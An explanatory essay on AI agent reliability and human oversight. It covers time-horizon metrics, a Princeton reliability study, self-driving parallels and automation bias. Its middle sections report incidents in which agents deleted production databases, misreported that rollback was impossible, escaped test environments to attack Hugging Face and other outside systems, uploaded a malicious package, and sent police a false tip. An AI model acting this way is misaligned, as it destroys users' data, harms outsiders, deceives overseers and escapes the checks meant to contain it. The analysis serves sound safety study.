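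Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. His criticism applies mainly to people who read the chart as a measure of all work. METR warns against that reading and expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses less detailed data to extend the method to other areas, including self-driving.

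### The Princeton study of reliability

A time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent will do the same thing when given the same task again, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested both in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

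The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and changed the format of the data. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds after a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
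- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right, plus a score that combines the two.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

The formula for consistent outcomes is short. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent. (An early preprint stated this calculation wrongly, until readers spotted the mistake.)

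Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves each task in three of five attempts scores 0.04. The first is easier to use safely because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it.

The second agent has an advantage if someone can recognise a correct result. With a 60% chance on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, while the first agent would stay at 60%. If nobody could check the results, nobody would know which attempt to use, and the chance that all five were right would be only 8%. Inconsistency is therefore most harmful in unsupervised work.

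Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. All the models still produced inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when a request was reworded, although most handled broken tools well. The newest models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall. But on GAIA they had barely improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some had become worse.

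The overall score behind the headline finding has weaknesses. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster, so it doesn't reflect the fall in rule-breaking. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so a flat score on those is no cause for concern. The consistency score also includes the order of the actions, which doesn't matter to a customer who gets the correct refund. The low scores for consistent outcomes are stronger evidence, though they are slightly too high. With only five attempts, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

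The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where they could, they also turned off the randomness in the models' output, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. They grant that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable, but only if its accuracy were nearly perfect, and current models are far from that.

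The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study omits GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, among others, so it can't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has since narrowed.

### The march of nines

Karpathy saw a similar gap while leading Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 had made him think the product was close. He now attributes the long wait to the "march of nines", in which each improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

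He expects the same of serious software, where a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

Steady exponential improvement would require equal work for each nine. On Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate, cutting failures on a given task to a tenth requires a horizon ten times as long, so each nine takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. If k is 0.6, each nine takes 5.5 doublings.

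| If horizons double every | Time per nine, constant failure rate | Time per nine, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |

By Karpathy's count, Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. This is close to the first figure in the table, but his count was too rough for the match to mean much.

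METR's data offer some support for the idea that each additional nine of reliability takes about as long as the last. In its original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. That would happen if developers were reducing the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success levels. But if developers spend more each year, each nine costs more than the last even when it takes the same time.

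Progress since 2025 has been faster than the original trend. The best 80% horizon in the table of models rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added those models to its chart 13 months apart, which implies a doubling time of under four months, although its set of tasks changed in between. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

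These gains suggest that each nine may take less time than it did at Tesla. They don't refute the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work, because they come from benchmark scores and from time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and nobody has measured the later nines. The Princeton results are a reason to doubt that the later nines will come as quickly. On OpenAI's real research tasks, its agents reached only 79% on the kind of work they did best, which is short of the first nine (90%).

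Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested that language models might avoid much of the slow work it took to make self-driving cars reliable. Self-driving teams spent years teaching cars to perceive the world and handle unexpected situations, whereas language models already have some common sense. Giving a model a new job might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still make many mistakes and have gaps to fill. He accepted that software can change and spread far faster than anything physical.

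That speed also increases the number of nines an agent needs. Patel pointed out that an agent that makes one serious mistake in every seven years' worth of work would make it much sooner than a person would, because it produces code constantly. OpenAI's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. At that pace, they do seven years of work in about 15 months.

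## What errors cost when the model can act

What an agent's serious mistake costs depends on what the agent was able to change, and on whether anyone can change it back.

### From an instruction to a deleted database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

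All agents act in much the same way. A person gives an instruction, and the model works out a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a command. Ordinary software reads the call and sends the command to the relevant service. The model's text has no effect until that service checks that the sender has permission and carries out the command.

| Step | What happened at PocketOS | What could have stopped it |
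|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A routine task in staging, a separate version of the system for testing | Keeping the agent's computer free of any access to live systems |
| Plan | Fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume | A person reading the plan |
| Tool call | One request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete the volume | Software that blocks deletions before they run |
| Permission | An access token from an unrelated file, valid for the whole account | A token limited to one project |
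| Changed state | Live data and its backups gone in nine seconds | A delay before deletion, or a backup stored elsewhere |

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that the process for creating a token made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Whichever account is right, the agent had far more permission than its task needed.

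Cursor's standing instructions also prohibited the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked, and PocketOS had added safety rules. Git manages code, so Cursor's rule did not literally cover a storage volume, though its purpose was clear enough. A written rule only makes some outputs less likely, while a limit on what the token permits holds whatever the model writes. Crane concluded that the token system and the server have to enforce the limits.

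### What can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can quickly put things back as they were, hard to reverse if doing so takes a lot of time, money or work, and irreversible if nobody can do so.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends more on the system than on the command. Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once. After the PocketOS case, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API as well. The same mistake should now do very little damage if somebody notices within two days, so the delay reduces expected harm without changing the error rate.

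PocketOS fared worse. The newest backup it could reach was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered all the data, but only after that day's disruption.

Replit's coding agent caused a similar loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission, but it still had access to the live database. It ran commands that wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

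The agent then wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide said a rollback covers database changes. A user who believed the agent would have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

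A watchful owner can still lose a production database, as Alexey Grigorev did in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes asking Claude Code to move a new website into the cloud setup that already ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but sharing one setup would save him $5 to $10 a month.

The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a list of the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that list on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the files from his old computer to his new one. The agent loaded the old list, which included the live platform, and proposed a command that would delete everything on the list. Grigorev thought the command was logical and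 let it run.

The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's support staff found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

All three owners got their data back, but Crane and Grigorev did only because a supplier held a copy that they couldn't reach themselves. In October 2026, the makers of a Swedish reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its premiere, and their backup failed. The raw footage survived, so they can edit the season again, but the work will involve hundreds of people and the premiere has moved to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

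Other actions leave nothing to restore. Nobody can take back a leaked secret or a dose of medicine that a patient has swallowed.

### Mistakes and broken limits

An agent's permissions, meaning what a computer system lets it do, can differ widely from its authority, meaning what the person in charge has allowed it to do. For example, a cleaner's key may open every office even though the cleaner is only allowed into some of them.

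Grigorev asked his agent to delete things and it deleted the wrong ones, which was a mistake within its authority. Replit's agent acted outside its authority, because Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The PocketOS agent made a mistake and also exceeded its authority. By its own account, it wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, or to use a token meant for another purpose.

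Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests. A model produces an account of its own actions the same way it produces any other text, and Replit's agent had been wrong about its own rollback. The record of the commands is better evidence of what happened.

Mistakes and overstepping limits need different remedies. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it won't necessarily stay within its limits, and it may find more ways past an obstacle. In several cases in 2026, models reached systems belonging to outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

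In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Willison (2026) wrote that month that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Also in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

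The break-in led Anthropic to search its test records. It found that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, first doing so in April. Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

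It is debatable whether these models exceeded their authority, because they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the test was in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. People therefore made the first error, but the models' actions still affected real organisations.

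Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs and notified the organisations. It later added software to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to leave a test. When the software detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Sometimes a model's instructions do not explicitly rule out a harmful action. On 18 July, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model in an automated test sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Its instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government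 sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and made them public on 9 October. It said they had minimal real-world impact, and it restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable. The US government now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

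An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Restoring a backup can't undo that, because the harm is that someone or something has read the files.

### Why no crash rate covers these cases

An incident rate looks tiny when it includes millions of records in which a model had little chance of reaching an outsider. Anthropic first reported that its models had affected outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. It counted these as three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, its count rose to four incidents and the rate fell to one per 120 million transcripts, although the models had not changed.

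The right measure of exposure would be the number of times an agent could have exceeded its authority, but nobody knows how to count those. One mile of city driving offers roughly the same chances to crash as the next, whereas an agent's opportunities to do harm depend on what it can access. An agent in a sealed test has no chance to attack an outsider, while one that finds a master token has many, and every new tool adds more.

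Failures are just as hard to count. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one failure or as 700, and whether the police tip broke a rule depends on how broadly one reads the instructions. A driverless car can also exceed its authority, as a Waymo did when it made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, but only through how it drives. Crashes also tend to leave damage and witnesses, whereas Anthropic had to search old records to find what its models had done. Nobody has measured how often employees misuse their access, so there is no human benchmark either.

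In a test, the total number of runs is known, so researchers can calculate a rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. This doesn't show how often agents take such actions in ordinary use, because researchers choose a test's tasks, tools and access, and a test meant to reveal a behaviour will contain far more opportunities for it than a normal working day.

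In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises an Anthropic document whose figures for Claude Mythos Preview suggest how large the gap can be. When testers wrote the beginning of the model's response for it, the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases. Anthropic's automated monitoring detected the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be compared precisely. An agent may also produce a hundred outputs in one task, so even at just under 0.01% per output, up to about 1% of such tasks could include a violation.

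Even a reliable rate would say nothing about severity. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure the two separately in their Princeton study, then combine them:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a serious violation, such as deleting a live database, in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of its tasks. Few companies would consider the two equally acceptable, which is a good reason to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation sets a separate target for the worst outcomes, at one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

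### What incident reports are good for

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in making the list long. As with Charlotin's database of court decisions, nobody knows how much work the cases came from, so the list can't show whether agents delete databases more often than people do. One reader of Grigorev's post asked whether he had also written a post after accidentally wiping a server by hand, and such accidents may be reported less often than those caused by agents.

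Individual entries can mislead too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records significant data loss, but Railway has since recovered the data. It is unclear whether an agent deleted the Swedish show's files. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that one had, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern.

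A single well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible and show which safeguard was missing. Railway added the missing delay to its API after one deletion, without needing to know the failure rate. Incident reports are therefore much more useful for repairing a system than for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to slow down and stop, out of traffic if possible. SAE International calls the result a minimal risk condition, but the risk is not always small. A Cruise car braked halfway through a left turn, and an oncoming Prius hit it. Pulling over can also be worse than staying put. In a 2023 crash, a Cruise car had already stopped when it tried to move to the side of the road, dragging the woman trapped underneath. California then withdrew Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars.

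An agent in difficulty can pause, undo its work or hand over to a person. Pausing is usually safer for an agent than for a car, because a stopped car can be hit by traffic. But an agent that stops halfway can leave a system in a state that nobody planned. Grigorev sensibly interrupted Terraform, but it had already created some of the duplicates, and the attempt to clear them up destroyed his platform. Waiting can also do harm if the agent was restarting a hospital's server or renewing a prescription that is about to run out.

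Attempts to undo an error can also go wrong. The deletion of Grigorev's platform was meant to undo an earlier error. Abdelwahab observes that agents often carry on after a mistake and make matters worse while trying to fix it, where a person would stop and ask for help. He works for the company whose API carried out the PocketOS deletion, so he has some reason to stress the agent's part, but Grigorev's experience is consistent with his observation. Even a successful rollback can lose valid data. Replit's discards every change made after the saved point, so on a busy shop's website it would erase genuine orders along with the agent's errors.

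Handing a problem to a person works only if someone who can solve it is available. Grigorev's database disappeared at about 11 p.m., and he had to pay for a faster reply from Amazon. Crane reached Railway's staff within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later they still couldn't tell him whether his data was recoverable. After a nine-second deletion, a person can only try to repair the damage, so for actions this fast the model has to hand over before it runs the command.

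A self-driving car needs only a few fallbacks because it only drives, while an agent needs one for each kind of thing it can change. Railway lets users review a batch of changes to their servers and discard any of them before they take effect, so an agent that stops while preparing the batch hasn't changed the servers. Software can also hold an email until someone approves it. Once the recipient has acted on the email, the agent can do little except tell someone.

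## What human supervisors catch and what they miss

Holding an agent's email for approval prevents harm only if the person approving it notices what is wrong. How many errors remain after review depends on two numbers:

residual error = model error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a model gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, 2% of the outputs are still wrong after review. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily lower that figure. If the model's error rate halves to 2.5%, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 20% of its errors, 2% of the outputs are still wrong.

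In the earlier billing example, System B was more accurate but unchecked. System A did less harm because a clerk checked its work and missed only 4% of the errors. If the clerk had missed 40%, 200 errors would have got through instead of 20, and System A's harm would have risen from $4,000 to $40,000, well above System B's $18,000.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Someone who finds a mistake in every twentieth document has good reason to keep reading carefully, but if the rate falls to one in a thousand, they learn that careful reading almost never finds a mistake. The drop in the share they catch cancels out part of any improvement in the model.

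Each caught error also takes more review time when errors are rarer. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs, or 50 hours in all, and catches 60% of the errors but wrongly stops 5% of the correct outputs. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 30 errors, at 1 hour 40 minutes each, and raises about 48 false alarms. If only 0.5% are wrong, the reviewer catches three errors in the same 50 hours, at nearly 17 hours each, and raises about 50 false alarms, so about 94% of the reviewer's objections are wrong.

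A false alarm wastes only time if someone rechecks the output and approves it. It does more damage if the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but also makes 1% of the correct outputs wrong. Review then cuts a 5% error rate to about 3%, but raises a 0.5% rate to about 1.2%. Once the model's error rate is below about 1.6%, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. They may still be worth keeping if the errors they remove are much more harmful than the ones they add.

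### Watching a car drive itself

Engineers had trouble supervising reliable machines long before driverless cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Citing experiments on attention, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

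Operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skill to do so. They take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, and then they need more skill than normal. They also don't know the plant's current state well enough. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

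Supervising a partly automated car can be harder than driving an ordinary one, because the supervisor has to handle emergencies without the preparation that steering provides. A driver who is constantly making small corrections already knows how fast the car is going and what is around it when an emergency begins.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

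Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. If so, a different operator would not have removed the risk. The NTSB also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each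 car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise used two.

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, so this isn't an example of Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

Driver assistance puts ordinary motorists in much the same position. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes an experiment that measured people's brain activity over four hours in a driving simulator. Activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though the participants were doing the driving. People who only have to watch the road might lose attention sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that. Her team also drove cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times, and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Anyone using that system has to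 be ready to brake for a person at any moment, even if they haven't needed to for months.

Cummings has no such objection to blind-spot warnings and automatic braking. With these, the person drives while the machine monitors, and each is better suited to that role.

### Waymo's remote helpers

Waymo's remote helpers respond to requests from cars rather than watching each car continuously. When a car's software is uncertain about something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a helper, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the helper does not steer or brake, and the software can reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

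Each remote helper covers too many cars to prevent a crash that develops within seconds, and is unlikely to catch a mistake that the software doesn't flag. Waymo's low injury rate therefore depends mainly on how the cars drive. Cummings, however, says the remote staff show that no car today is truly self-driving, because people are "babysitting" all of them. Both views are reasonable, because the driving is unsupervised in the sense that nobody approves a turn before the car makes it, but the service as a whole still needs people.

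A fleet of self-driving cars can need many human helpers at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets because, Cummings says, they were waiting to hear from their remote operators. Seventy helpers could easily handle 1,000 requests spread over a day, but if 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes.

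A company could supervise an agent in the same way, by having it ask a person only when it is unsure. How well this works depends on how well the agent can recognise its likely mistakes, and the Princeton tests showed little improvement in this ability on general tasks.

### Doctors given wrong advice

A doctor checking a model's diagnosis has more time than a driver, but may still accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

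*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

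Three doctors graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's advice was unaltered. If those physicians did as well as the others on the unaltered cases, their top choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. They still avoided most of the errors, but not always by catching them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

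The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

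Radiologists did worse still in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

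The advice was wrong in half of the cases in one experiment and for 30% of the later mammograms in the other. Doctors using a good system would see far fewer errors, and those errors would do less harm in total, but their rarity might make each one harder to catch.

### When the pair does worse than the model

Those trials show what happens when the model is wrong. A company deciding whether to keep its reviewers also needs to know what they do with correct answers.

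*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to put scores for accuracy, error and quality on one scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

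The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
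| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have no sound basis for overruling an AI that can.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In data from 420 papers, up to 26 October 2026, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small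 samples of their work by hand. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different sets of studies.

In a trial with 50 physicians described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model made almost no use of its advantage. Written cases suit a model, though, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what matters.

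In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The results therefore give serious reason not to assume that a human check always helps. But they measure average performance, and an owner may care more about the worst errors. A reviewer who makes ten trivial answers wrong but stops one fatal dose is still worth having, even though the average score falls.

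### Code review at double the load

Experiments usually give reviewers a fixed number of cases. At work, a model that produces more also leaves its reviewers with more to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Programmers submit these changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before the new code is added to the main codebase. The study covered 196,212 pull requests.

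The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

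The amount of unreviewed code grew more than the percentages alone suggest. If the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume grew to 3.1 times its original size, the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold.

Yet reverts, which undo a change after it has gone in, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Most of the lost review may have been catching little. Or the damage may not have appeared yet, since a revert usually follows an obvious fault, and a security hole or badly organised code can go unnoticed for years. The researchers say their measures could miss such problems. They also studied only one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it may have applied its label for AI-written changes more often to safer ones.

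In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also report that larger and more numerous AI-assisted changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, even instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

### Approving an agent's commands

Code review happens after an agent has written code, but many coding agents also ask for permission before they run a command. Such a request could have stopped the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, although Grigorev read the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform and let it run.

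In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they supervised better, because it leaves out the mistakes they failed to notice.

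Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

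Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline, since every harmless request gives a person less reason to read the next.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people probably take more care with their own database. These two problems do not explain the steep decline during a session as well.

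Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some had no doubt changed their minds about what they wanted, so a rejected plan isn't always a caught error, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can judge them by what they want done without knowing what each line of code does.

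### Checks built for human mistakes

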